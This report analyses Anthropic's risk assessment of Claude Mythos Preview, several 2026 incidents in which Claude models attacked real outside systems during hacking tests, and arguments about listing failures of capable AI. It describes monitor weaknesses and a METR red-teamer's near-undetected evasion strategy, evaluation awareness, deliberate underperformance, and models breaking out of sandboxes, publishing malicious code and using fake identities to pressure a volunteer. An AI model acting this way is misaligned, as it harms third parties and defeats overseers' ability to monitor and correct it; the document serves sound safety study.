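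Anthropic rates none of these 21 factors above moderate, with 11 moderate and 10 weak. For poisoned training data and unauthorized internal copies, the only moderate factor is a judgment about the model's inclinations, so if that judgment is wrong, only weak factors remain.

In a pilot report on an older model, Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) named nine pathways, three of which are no longer on the list. Two of these concern sabotage inside other AI companies and inside governments, and Anthropic set outside use aside in 2026 because few outsiders had access to Mythos Preview. The third was leaks meant to harm the company. In 2025, Anthropic was least able to rule out this pathway, though it was also the furthest from a catastrophe. One early version of Mythos Preview did publish an employee's internal material on a public page, apparently through recklessness.

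#### Other pathways

Anthropic claims that the six pathways, together with others that the same safeguards would address, cover the vast majority of the risk. It does not claim that its list is complete, and says that nobody understands the space of such risks deeply. Relying on safeguards that also address unlisted pathways is a sensible way to deal with missed hazards. If the monitoring catches any suspicious use of the company's computers, it doesn't matter much whether somebody had listed that particular use.

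The argument works only if the safeguards are that general, and the monitoring gives some reason to doubt that they are. It has two stages. In the first, AI models read records of the work that Claude does inside the company and flag anything suspicious. In the second, software filters out most of the flags, so that researchers read only about 50 records a week. On two occasions, Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The first stage flagged both incidents, but the second did not pass them on to researchers, probably because it concentrates on a list of high-risk pathways that did not cover them.

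### The chance of an attempt and the chance of success

Anthropic points out that a model causes harm by one of these pathways only if it attempts something harmful and the attempt succeeds. It therefore assesses the two separately:

chance of harm = chance of an attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds

It does not quantify either. The invented figures below compare two models that are equally likely to be misaligned. The newer one is better at hiding its intentions and carrying them out. For simplicity, the figures assume that a misaligned model always makes an attempt and that the reviewers never raise a false alarm.

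| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is misaligned, before the review | 2% | 2% |
| Chance that the review would detect this | 90% | 50% |
| Chance that it is misaligned, after a clean review | 0.2% | 1% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 20% |
| Chance of harm | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 500 |

The third row follows from Bayes' rule. For the older model, it is (0.02 × 0.1) / (0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98), or about 0.2%. Greater capability has made success four times as likely and the same clean review less convincing, so the estimated chance of an attempt is five times as high. The overall risk is therefore about 20 times as high, although the newer model is no more likely to be misaligned.

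Better alignment might not make up the difference. If the newer model started with half the chance of being misaligned, 1% instead of 2%, its chance of causing harm would still be about 1 in 1,000. Anthropic can therefore call Mythos Preview both its best-aligned model so far and the one that probably poses the greatest alignment risk. The company compares it to a skilled mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* concludes more generally that alignment does not necessarily create safety.

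#### The evidence for each estimate

In 2025, Anthropic could argue that Claude Opus 4 was too unreliable for complex sabotage, since it often made clear errors on tasks that took more than tens of minutes. It cannot say this of Mythos Preview, which it believes might be able to do everything the six pathways require if nobody monitored it and it could retry after failing. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on whether the model could do these things secretly and on the first attempt.

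The main test of secrecy is SHADE-Arena, in which a model has to complete an ordinary task and a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. When models reasoned at length and the monitor could read their reasoning, earlier models almost never succeeded, while Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time. That rate is low, but the tests do not match the real pathways closely, and Anthropic cannot rule out that the model did badly on purpose.

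Results like these support both parts of the estimate, the chance of an attempt and the chance that it succeeds. The review would probably have caught a model that is bad at keeping secrets, and such a model's attempts would probably fail. But if the model is better at secrecy than the tests show, both an attempt and its success are more likely than Anthropic thinks. A fault tree has the same problem when one mistake can delete both the data and the backup.

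The monitoring is also weaker against someone who knows how it works. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking it. The monitor largely withstood about half of the strategies, and a later version withstood about three quarters. It detected almost nothing against the best strategy. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview would be unlikely to find such a strategy without inside information, and acknowledges that it relies significantly on keeping the system's weak points secret.

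Anthropic also argues that a model that attempted harm once would probably do so repeatedly, which would give the monitor several chances to catch it. It calculates that even at the rate most likely to produce exactly one attempt, the model would more often make either none or at least two than exactly one. With 100 opportunities and a 1% chance of an attempt at each, the probabilities are 37% for no attempt, 37% for exactly one and 26% for two or more. The calculation is correct, but it does not establish the claim, because in more than half of the cases with any attempt there is only one, and the monitor gets a single chance.

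### Could the review have found a misaligned model?

One way to test an alignment review is to give the reviewers a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known fault. By April 2026, Anthropic had run four such exercises, and its auditors had found the fault in all but the latest.

The earlier successes are real but limited. Human investigators found the fault in a small model, Claude Haiku 3.5, the only major case in which the trainers had worked hard to hide it. Later, an automated audit identified four misaligned versions of Claude Sonnet 4 as less well aligned than normal ones. A person working with an automated auditor also picked out three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that researchers had trained to undermine Anthropic, without wrongly flagging two harmless ones, but nobody had explicitly trained those three to hide what they were doing. In a related test without human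 help, the automated audit found seven of ten odd behaviors. One of the three it missed resembled sandbagging on research, the first of the six pathways.

In the latest exercise, the model put bugs into code, but only after several sessions with the same memory file. The audit did not find this. Anthropic replies that the audit was not meant to catch behavior that appears in neither the tests nor the company's current work, and that its monitoring detects both this model's sabotage and the data used to train it.

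These are fair points, but they mean that a clean audit covers only the company's current practices. Anthropic concedes that a new tool could bring out such a fault. Software companies often adopt new tools, and somebody would have to notice that the audit no longer applied.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, takes the failed exercise as confirmation that a misaligned model would pass all the evaluations by using fairly simple strategies, if it settled on them in training without anyone noticing. He still accepts Anthropic's view of this model and considers human misuse the more pressing danger for now.

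### Evaluation awareness

Reviews are also harder if a model can tell that it is being tested, because it may behave differently when it isn't. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness." A model may recognize a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning, so Anthropic used a tool that translates the model's internal signals into short English descriptions. In one case, the model played a shopping assistant on an illegal market and refused to help buy enriched uranium. Its written reasoning was about the dangers of nuclear proliferation, but the tool's description of its internal signals mentioned a safety evaluation.

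| Where Anthropic looked | Share with signs of evaluation awareness |
|---|---|
| Test conversations | About 29% |
| Individual turns in tests | 7.6%, with another 9.4% unclear |
| Individual turns in real programming work | About 0.3% |

The two figures for tests differ because a whole conversation is counted if the model suspects a test in even one turn. Anthropic considers the 29% low enough for the tests to be informative. But the awareness was especially common when the model faced shutdown, had a lot of freedom in high-stakes situations, or discovered wrongdoing, which are among the situations that matter most in an alignment review. Anthropic saw no obvious difference in the model's behavior in these situations, which is somewhat reassuring.

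Researchers also suppressed the internal signals associated with tests and ran the audit again on an early version of the model. The model became more willing to help with misuse. Deception increased only slightly, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even with the signals suppressed, this version misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 normally did. The result counts against the idea that the model was behaving well only for the reviewers. However, Anthropic has no direct evidence that the technique would expose a model that was doing this, and it did not use the technique in its most realistic tests.

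The British government's AI Security Institute also tested Mythos Preview and found that the model did not spontaneously try to sabotage safety research. However, every model the institute tested could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked. The institute concluded that good behavior in the tests is not enough to show that models will never undermine safety work. In a different outside test, researchers gave an early version of Mythos Preview a research session that already contained small acts of sabotage, and it was more than twice as likely as Claude Opus 4.6 to continue them.

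Anthropic deals with evaluation awareness mainly by relying on records of real work inside the company, where there is no test to recognize. These records are its strongest evidence, and staff learned of many of the incidents from them. But the company can collect them only after it has given the model real access, so they can't replace a review that is supposed to come first. A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. Anthropic reports that in one of the later incidents, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it was attacking targets on the real internet.

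### Errors in Anthropic's own process

Anthropic admits to errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security. The most important one concerns the model's written reasoning, which monitors read for signs of bad intentions. The company tries not to reward or penalize a model for this reasoning, because doing so might teach it to write reasoning that looks good regardless of what it does.

A technical fault let the software that calculated rewards see Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The same fault had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much difference it made, but thinks it may have improved the model's ability to keep secrets. If so, the fault weakened one of the main arguments in the analysis, because Anthropic relies on the model being bad at keeping secrets.

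Other errors were more ordinary. A check of the training exercises missed some that rewarded cheating, and some sandboxes were set up in ways that might have let the model escape. Anthropic does not think any of this poses a significant safety risk with a model of this capability, but it says the same standard of rigor "would be insufficient for more capable future models". It adds in the system card that it is not confident it has found all such problems.

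### The case for "very low"

Apart from the reckless shortcuts, Anthropic's reviewers found no tendency in Mythos Preview that would significantly raise the risk. The model may have no such tendency, it may have hidden one, or the tests may have failed to bring one out. Anthropic considers successful hiding unlikely because the model is poor at keeping secrets. For example, it could not reliably protect a password over a long conversation. Anthropic also thinks the tests are unlikely to have missed a dangerous tendency, because the staff's everyday use of the model probably includes opportunities for all six pathways. It concludes with "moderate confidence" that the model has no unknown tendencies of this kind. The monitoring and security reduce the remaining risk.

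The argument about hiding is the more fragile of the two because it assumes that the model did its best in the secrecy tests. Anthropic thinks deliberate underperformance is unlikely, mainly because the results fit the trend from earlier models and the model's written reasoning showed no sign of it. But in one test of a different ability, the model had several unfairly good solutions to choose from and submitted a weaker one to look less suspicious.

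#### METR on the 2025 pilot

METR had raised a related objection the year before. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was very low but not fully negligible. It based this conclusion on claims that the model was unreliable on very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, answered its questions and revised the text in response. METR's list of problems shrank from six significant and 17 minor ones to three significant and nine minor ones.

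METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees with the overall conclusion but not all of the reasoning. Its main objection is that a model might be able to think about a misaligned goal, or notice a test, without writing anything down. METR called this "instinctual" reasoning, and thought Claude Opus 4 could in theory do a significant amount of it without the evaluations making it obvious. METR still considered this unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were so limited.

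That reassurance is weaker for Mythos Preview because the model is much more capable, and the 24-hour review had found it substantially better at reasoning without writing its steps down. METR also reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to an unredacted version, and published its review in March (METR, 2026). When Anthropic published the analysis of Mythos Preview, it had shown the redacted passages to its internal reviewers and said some outside reviewers would see them later.

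#### How much does a clean review add?

In a 2026 post, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned, challenges Anthropic's claim that the review would probably have detected a coherently misaligned Mythos Preview. Redwood considers such reviews weak evidence. It does not conclude that deploying the model was reckless, because models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe even without the review's evidence.

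In the invented figures for the newer model, a clean result from a review that catches half of all misaligned models lowers the estimated probability of misalignment from 2% to 1%. The final estimate is low mainly because the starting estimate was low. If reviewers had started at 40%, the same result would have left them at 25%.

The low starting estimate for Mythos Preview comes partly from experience with earlier Claude models, none of which showed signs of dangerous, coherent goals after release. Anthropic gives this argument less weight than it used to, because the jump in capability from Claude Opus 4.6 was larger than those between previous releases. A "very low" rating for a later model would need either a better reason for a low starting estimate or a review that catches far more than half of misaligned models.

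## The 2026 tests in which Claude models attacked real systems

In the first seven months of 2026, Claude models broke into outside organizations' computer systems in four incidents, all during tests that were supposed to be sealed off from the internet. Anthropic runs such tests before a release to measure how well a new model can hack. It published an assessment of the incidents on September 9 and acknowledged that its pre-release reviews had not warned of misalignment this severe.

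Each test was a "capture the flag" exercise built by an outside company, Irregular. The model had to break into a fictional target's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The prompts also did not specify which systems were off limits. As is usual in these tests, the models ran without the safeguards that stop released versions from helping with cyberattacks.

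| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | What the model did to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up did not work | Broke into a third party's machine and read one person's private information |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The fictional target had almost the same name as a real company | Attacked the real company in four runs, and in the worst one downloaded user data and deleted an account |
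| Internal research model | The target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped when it recognized the company |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Its plan required publishing software, and the public registry it could reach was the real one | Published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed, then used a leaked login to enter a security company's database |

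In every incident except the one involving Mythos 5, the model turned to outside systems after failing to get the flag from its intended target. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times. Luck helped limit the damage. The 15 systems that installed the Mythos 5 package apparently belonged to security companies that check new software in isolation, and the registry removed the package within an hour.

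### Two searches of the records

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company checked 141,006 test runs and identified three incidents by the next day. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed the attacks.

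This search missed a batch of transcripts in which the models had also had internet access. Anthropic found the batch in August while collecting material for METR, the nonprofit it had asked to investigate, and found the Opus 4.6 incident in it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including records of training and of many tests unrelated to hacking. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

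This is fairly good evidence that such incidents were rare, but finding the four again is a weak test of the search, since Anthropic already knew about them. A search with a 50% chance of detecting each incident would still find all four 1 time in 16.

The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, before the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview and the risk analysis that followed. Anthropic therefore already had a record of a serious attack by a model on outsiders when its reviewers were estimating how Claude might cause harm. Nobody had read it, because the company generally ran automated checks on only a sample of its test transcripts.

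### How the diagnosis changed

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. (A harness is the software that runs a model in a test.) By its account, the models had been misinformed and had, arguably reasonably, mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic added that its newest model, the research model, had stopped when it realized its target was real.

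By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were. It now identified two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

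The main evidence comes from replaying the transcripts. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of it to be real. During the incident, the model clearly identified only 1% as real. This is partly because nobody asked it at the time, but it explicitly treated 72% of the evidence as simulated.

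Anthropic also replayed the transcript with edits made just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. When the edits made the internet look more real, the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route. So a mistaken belief that the target wasn't real can't fully explain the model's behavior.

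The research model's behavior also looked worse when Anthropic replayed the moment when it had recognized a real company. The model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. If each set of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If its decisions were closely linked, it might have continued indefinitely.

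Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognized that the company was real but assumed that it had permission to attack. More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice that access was not allowed cut the share of replays in which the model touched the company's systems from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was reading without altering anything.

Anthropic could not establish whether Mythos 5 knew that its reasoning was wrong. The model admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when researchers called the question a private note, compared with 13% otherwise, which hints that it was withholding something. Tools for reading its internal signals also gave weak evidence of this. But none of the models pursued a goal beyond its exercise, and Anthropic found no attempts to conceal evidence.

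### Running the scenario again

Anthropic then built simulated versions of the incidents and tested several models in them. In one scenario, the model can capture the flag only by going outside the permitted area. Severe harm in this scenario includes breaking into a third party's system, planting malicious software or deceiving a person. In a second scenario, the model gets ordinary programming tasks that it cannot finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

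| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The two newest models in the table, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did much better than Mythos 5 in both scenarios. But in the first, they did no better than Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in four runs. A score of about 30% is therefore not low enough to show that a model would not attack outsiders. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built.

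The rates in the first scenario are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because another AI model simulates the environment and tries to provoke bad behavior. The newer models took severely harmful actions only after writing that the environment was simulated, which it was. Anthropic therefore does not know how much the results show about how the models would behave on the real internet.

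### Missed, misrated or untested?

Anthropic says that its testing "did not anticipate" the incidents, and also that they do not represent a new kind of misalignment. Both statements can be true because the company had described milder forms of both faults in earlier system cards, including the reckless shortcuts of Mythos Preview, but had not anticipated the circumstances in which these faults would do serious damage.

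| Hazard | What Anthropic knew beforehand | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| A model does serious harm in order to finish its task | It had seen and reported milder cases | Misrated |
| A model explains away signs that its actions are harmful | It had described examples but did not measure the tendency closely | Untested |
| An exercise has no permitted solution and looks partly real | It had never run a cybersecurity test like this | Untested |
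| A partner's test environment is open to the internet | Neither company knew about the connection | Missed |

By Anthropic's own account, the first row is misrated, since the incidents changed the company's view of how severe the consequences could be. Anthropic's six risk pathways would not have corrected the rating, because none covers a model that steals a third party's data to win an exercise.

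A decision during the training of Mythos 5 shows how easily reviewers can underrate this hazard. Anthropic trained one version with early forms of exercises that teach a model to respect boundaries, and another without them. One such exercise makes a task impossible and rewards the model only if it accepts this. The second version was also penalized for asking the user unnecessary questions. It scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Staff found it much more usable, so Anthropic chose it for release. The company is now reasonably confident that removing the exercises was a mistake. OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-4o in 2025, when it let users' approval outweigh a faint warning.

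The third row is better described as "untested" than as a missed hazard, because the discarded training exercises show that somebody at Anthropic had already thought about how models respond to impossible tasks. Time was another obstacle. Each of the runs in the incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the longest would not have fitted into a 24-hour review. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy institute, had drawn attention to this weakness. It argued that live monitoring and staged release should matter more than tests done in advance.

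#### The open network connection

The configuration error is itself a hazard, and the most ordinary one here. In hazard analysis terms, the dangerous state is that a model without safeguards can reach the internet while everyone in charge believes it cannot. Anthropic knew about misconfigured sandboxes in its own training, but its security work had not extended to partners' test environments. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The company had also relied largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration itself.

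STPA might have found this hazard. An analyst would have listed "start the exercise" as a command and asked how giving it too early could be dangerous. One obvious danger is that nobody has yet confirmed that the environment is sealed. The analyst would then have asked which of the two companies was responsible for confirming it. The same analysis should have shown that a model needs a working way to give up. All this is easier to see after the incidents, and an analyst who left the outside partner off the diagram would still have missed the hazard.

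### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

In late July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in its own tests. It had set seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks, in a total of 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them, both in one run. Mythos 5 took the other 17, in 9 of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

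In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a volunteer to accept it, but the volunteer refused. One agent also posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and stopped all the runs within an hour. They found no evidence of real-world harm.

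AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. This weakens Anthropic's July explanation, because the agents attacked outsiders even though no one had opened the connection by mistake. The type of failure was also different, because AISI had considered the hazard but misrated it. It had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models became more capable.

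The task itself contributed to the problem in both places. Errors in some of AISI's prompts led agents to believe, wrongly, that they had to go beyond the challenge's limits to solve it. However, some agents with correct instructions also misbehaved.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reran the scenario for AISI in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It also gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. Models from other companies showed similar faults, though less prominently. The researchers advise evaluators to count bad behavior as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. By that standard, the 31% and 33% scores of Anthropic's newer models are more worrying than the company's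 caveats suggest.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organizations disagree about whether newer Claude models behave better because of improved training or because they are aware of being tested. If the cause is awareness, the improvement might disappear in real use.

### Smaller incidents, and OpenAI's

On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four further kinds of behavior:

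- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier ones and says they had minimal effects. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

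These cases show part of the same gap. Anthropic again already knew about the tendency to work around obstacles. But some cases came from everyday use inside the company, so the tendency is not confined to hacking exercises with a faulty network. In September, Anthropic had called the behavior in the four incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to attack anything. The severe forms may still be unlikely there, but milder forms clearly occur.

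The Hugging Face incident differs because OpenAI's models found a previously unknown flaw and broke out of a sandbox that was actually closed. OpenAI had already listed the relevant dangers, with cyberattacks as a tracked category and models that undermine their own safeguards as a research category. Listing them did not prevent the loss, which happened during a test of hacking ability, one of the procedures meant to control the danger of cyberattacks.

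IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) reports that earlier OpenAI models had met the same obstacle and given up. Their failure was weak evidence of what a more capable model would do. IST also identifies three conditions common to the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI: some safeguards were off, nobody was monitoring the runs in real time, and there was some route to the internet. A reviewer could have checked for all three without knowing anything about the model's motives.

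### What Anthropic and AISI added

Anthropic's standard alignment tests before release now include the exercise without a permitted solution, the sandbox test, and a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack. None of Anthropic's released models carried out that attack in simulation, but a version of Opus 4.8 did so in 38% of runs after researchers deliberately trained it on flawed exercises that rewarded cheating. This supports Anthropic's view that cheating in training can lead to more serious misconduct, and shows that the test can detect a model with this fault.

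Other changes deal with the environment. Anthropic now asks partners who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to:

- confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed;
- have the model try to escape under close supervision, before the real test;
- check that the task can be solved;
- state what is off limits as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", and not as a claim about the environment;
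- monitor each run as it happens and end it if the model goes out of bounds.

AISI is making similar changes to its network controls, monitoring and task checks. These measures should work even if nobody fixes the models' reasoning. Instructions are the weakest measure. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 of its task's limits immediately before its next action, it stopped 90% of the time, compared with only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

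Monitoring has a similar weakness if it depends on what the model writes. One of Anthropic's existing monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. Anthropic's new blocking monitors reliably caught the behavior in all the incidents Anthropic tested.

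### Should every incident become a test?

Adding a test after each incident takes little effort compared with the harm of letting the incident happen again. It also gives developers something definite to measure. Anthropic says an earlier set of simulations, in which models resorted to blackmail, led to substantial improvement on those scenarios. Four incidents are too few to compare models, so without a replication, nobody would have known that Mythos 5 was so much worse than its predecessors.

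The obvious objection is that Anthropic adds these tests only after accidents happen. Anthropic acknowledges that other gaps in its tests probably remain. A company that adds tests only after incidents must also notice the incidents first, and the January incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

A test can also lose its value once models recognize it. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' conduct in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six behaved worse in the tests, whereas people usually fear that models will behave better when tested. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose shifted the results substantially, and an incorrect purpose shifted them substantially in the opposite direction. Anthropic has published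 the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can study it, and a future model that has learned about the incident may guess the purpose of a test that closely copies it.

This recognition seems to be increasing. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that awareness of being tested apparently influenced a choice in 43% of audit conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% with Mythos 5.1. The post criticizes Anthropic for saying little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse.

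An incident is more useful if reviewers work out which circumstances mattered and then vary them, as a HAZOP team does with its guide words. These incidents suggest at least five yes-or-no questions. Is the target still running? Does the prompt describe the network correctly? Does the give-up command work? Does the prompt specify what is off limits? Does a real organization share the target's name? The answers can combine in 32 ways, and four incidents can cover at most four of those combinations.

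Varying the circumstances can also show which controls work. When Anthropic gave the research model a clear way to abandon its task without penalty, the model abandoned it every time within four turns of losing its target. The sandbox scenario is a step toward varying the circumstances because it moves the impossible task from hacking to ordinary programming. Anthropic also plans tests with several agents and tests that run for thousands of turns. Some of its researchers already simulate invented harmful situations before anything similar has happened. This avoids waiting for an accident, but it again depends on what people can imagine.

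### METR's investigation

The diagnosis changed between July and September, which is a good reason for someone other than the developer to investigate. Anthropic has given METR wide access to transcripts, including ones from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information with it. The first agreement was for eight weeks, with an option to extend. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published any findings on the four incidents. Irregular was conducting its own investigation, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

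METR did publish a different review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. METR's work for OpenAI on the Hugging Face incident was also narrow. IST notes that METR was to answer a specific set of questions, not look for root causes. AISI said in August it intended to have METR review its incident too, but had not yet settled the scope.

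## Whether reviewers can list the failures of a more capable system

With better preparation, reviewers might have caught much of what they missed in 2025 and 2026. They could easily have added a sycophancy test or a check that a network was really closed. But some writers argue that however well reviewers prepare, they cannot list every failure of a system more capable than they are, because it will find options they did not consider. The best-known version of this argument is by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of AI that surpasses human abilities.

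### Ordinary paranoia and the security mindset

Yudkowsky starts from a distinction between two skills in computer security, which a fictional security professional explains in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017). Programmers with ordinary paranoia imagine attacks and block each one, while those with a security mindset ask which assumptions the system's safety depends on and try to do without them.

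The main example is a file of passwords. An ordinary paranoid programmer encrypts the file and hides the key elsewhere on the disk. Hiding more keys adds little, because an attacker who can read the disk directly can probably read them all. A better design stores only a "hash" of each password, a scrambled version that the computer can compare with a login attempt but cannot turn back into the password. The system no longer depends on the assumption that nobody can read the file.

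The phrase "security mindset" comes from the security expert Bruce Schneier. In *The Security Mindset* (2008), he recalls a toy ant farm that came with a card for ordering the ants. A friend was surprised that ants could come by mail, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to any address a stranger wrote on the card.

By this standard, most lists of AI risks come from ordinary paranoia, since each entry is a failure that somebody imagined. *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a sequel to the dialogue, allows that ordinary paranoia may be enough for a simple, familiar system, where a careful programmer can look up the usual defenses, but a very novel system has no established defenses.

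MIRI's *AGI Ruin* applies the argument to AI. A powerful system "searches parts of the option space we don't", so its overseers cannot check every possibility it examines. They also cannot tell from a plan whether its consequences will be good, because the plan takes effect in a world they only partly understand. Yudkowsky compares this to showing a thirteenth-century person the design of an air conditioner. The person could study every part and still not see why the air comes out cold. Reviewers might similarly read a dangerous plan and not recognize the danger.

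A system that is less competent than people overall can still surprise them if it searches among options they find hard to think about, according to *Cognitive uncontainability* on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky explained many of these ideas.

None of this proves that listing failures is hopeless. Yampolskiy, whose work MIT's causal taxonomy builds on, relates the unpredictability of AI to Rice's theorem, which says that no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will show a given kind of behavior. Engineers can still prove something about a particular program that they designed to be easy to check. Yampolskiy also defines unpredictability as being unable to predict "precisely and consistently", so reviewers who cannot predict a system's exact actions may still be able to say what kind of harm to guard against.

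### Chance and search

The argument depends on the difference between accidental failures and failures that something selects. In MIRI's dialogue, a program accepts about 10^2400 inputs, of which 10^100 make it misbehave. Someone trying a billion random inputs a second would not hit a bad one before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the program might find one in an afternoon.

Suppose there are 100 equally likely routes to a loss, and reviewers have effectively guarded 95 of them. A single random fault has a 5% chance of getting through, and the chance that at least one of 20 independent random faults gets through is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A system that can recognize an unguarded route can get through on its first try.

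Real systems fall between these extremes. Suppose a system can rule out 80 of the guarded routes and then picks at random from the remaining 20. Five of those are open, so each try has a 25% chance of success.

| Routes with guards | One random try | 20 random tries | 20 tries after ruling out 80 guarded routes | A system that recognizes open routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 of 100 | 5% | 64% | More than 99% | Succeeds on the first try |
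| 99 of 100 | 1% | 18% | 64% | Succeeds on the first try |
| 100 of 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% | Never succeeds |

Guarding four more routes cuts the accident rate by four-fifths but makes no difference to the system in the last column. A list of failures that looks excellent by ordinary engineering standards can therefore be inadequate for a capable AI.

The last column applies only if the system has a reason to use an open route, but it doesn't have to be hostile. MIRI's security professional says that what matters "isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part". A system that tries hard to finish a legitimate task will also favor any shortcut that works, including one its reviewers forgot to close.

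### Predicting the loss without predicting the route

The best reply to the pessimistic argument also comes from Yudkowsky. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* discusses Deep Blue, IBM's champion chess program. Its programmers could not predict its exact moves, since anyone who could would play as well as the program. But they knew that it would try to win, and they could predict the result of its moves better than the moves.

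An analyst who starts from losses can take advantage of this. The company with the database agent can keep a copy of the customer records on a separate system that the agent has no login for, without listing every way the agent might destroy both the records and the backup. The copy protects the records whether the agent misreads an instruction or uses a method nobody has thought of.

The reply seems to require knowing the system's goals, which was easy with Deep Blue and is much harder with a language model. But as Arbital also notes, observers may be more certain of a capable agent's intermediate strategies than of its goals. Most long tasks are easier with more access and more computing power, so reviewers can restrict both without knowing how the system would use them.

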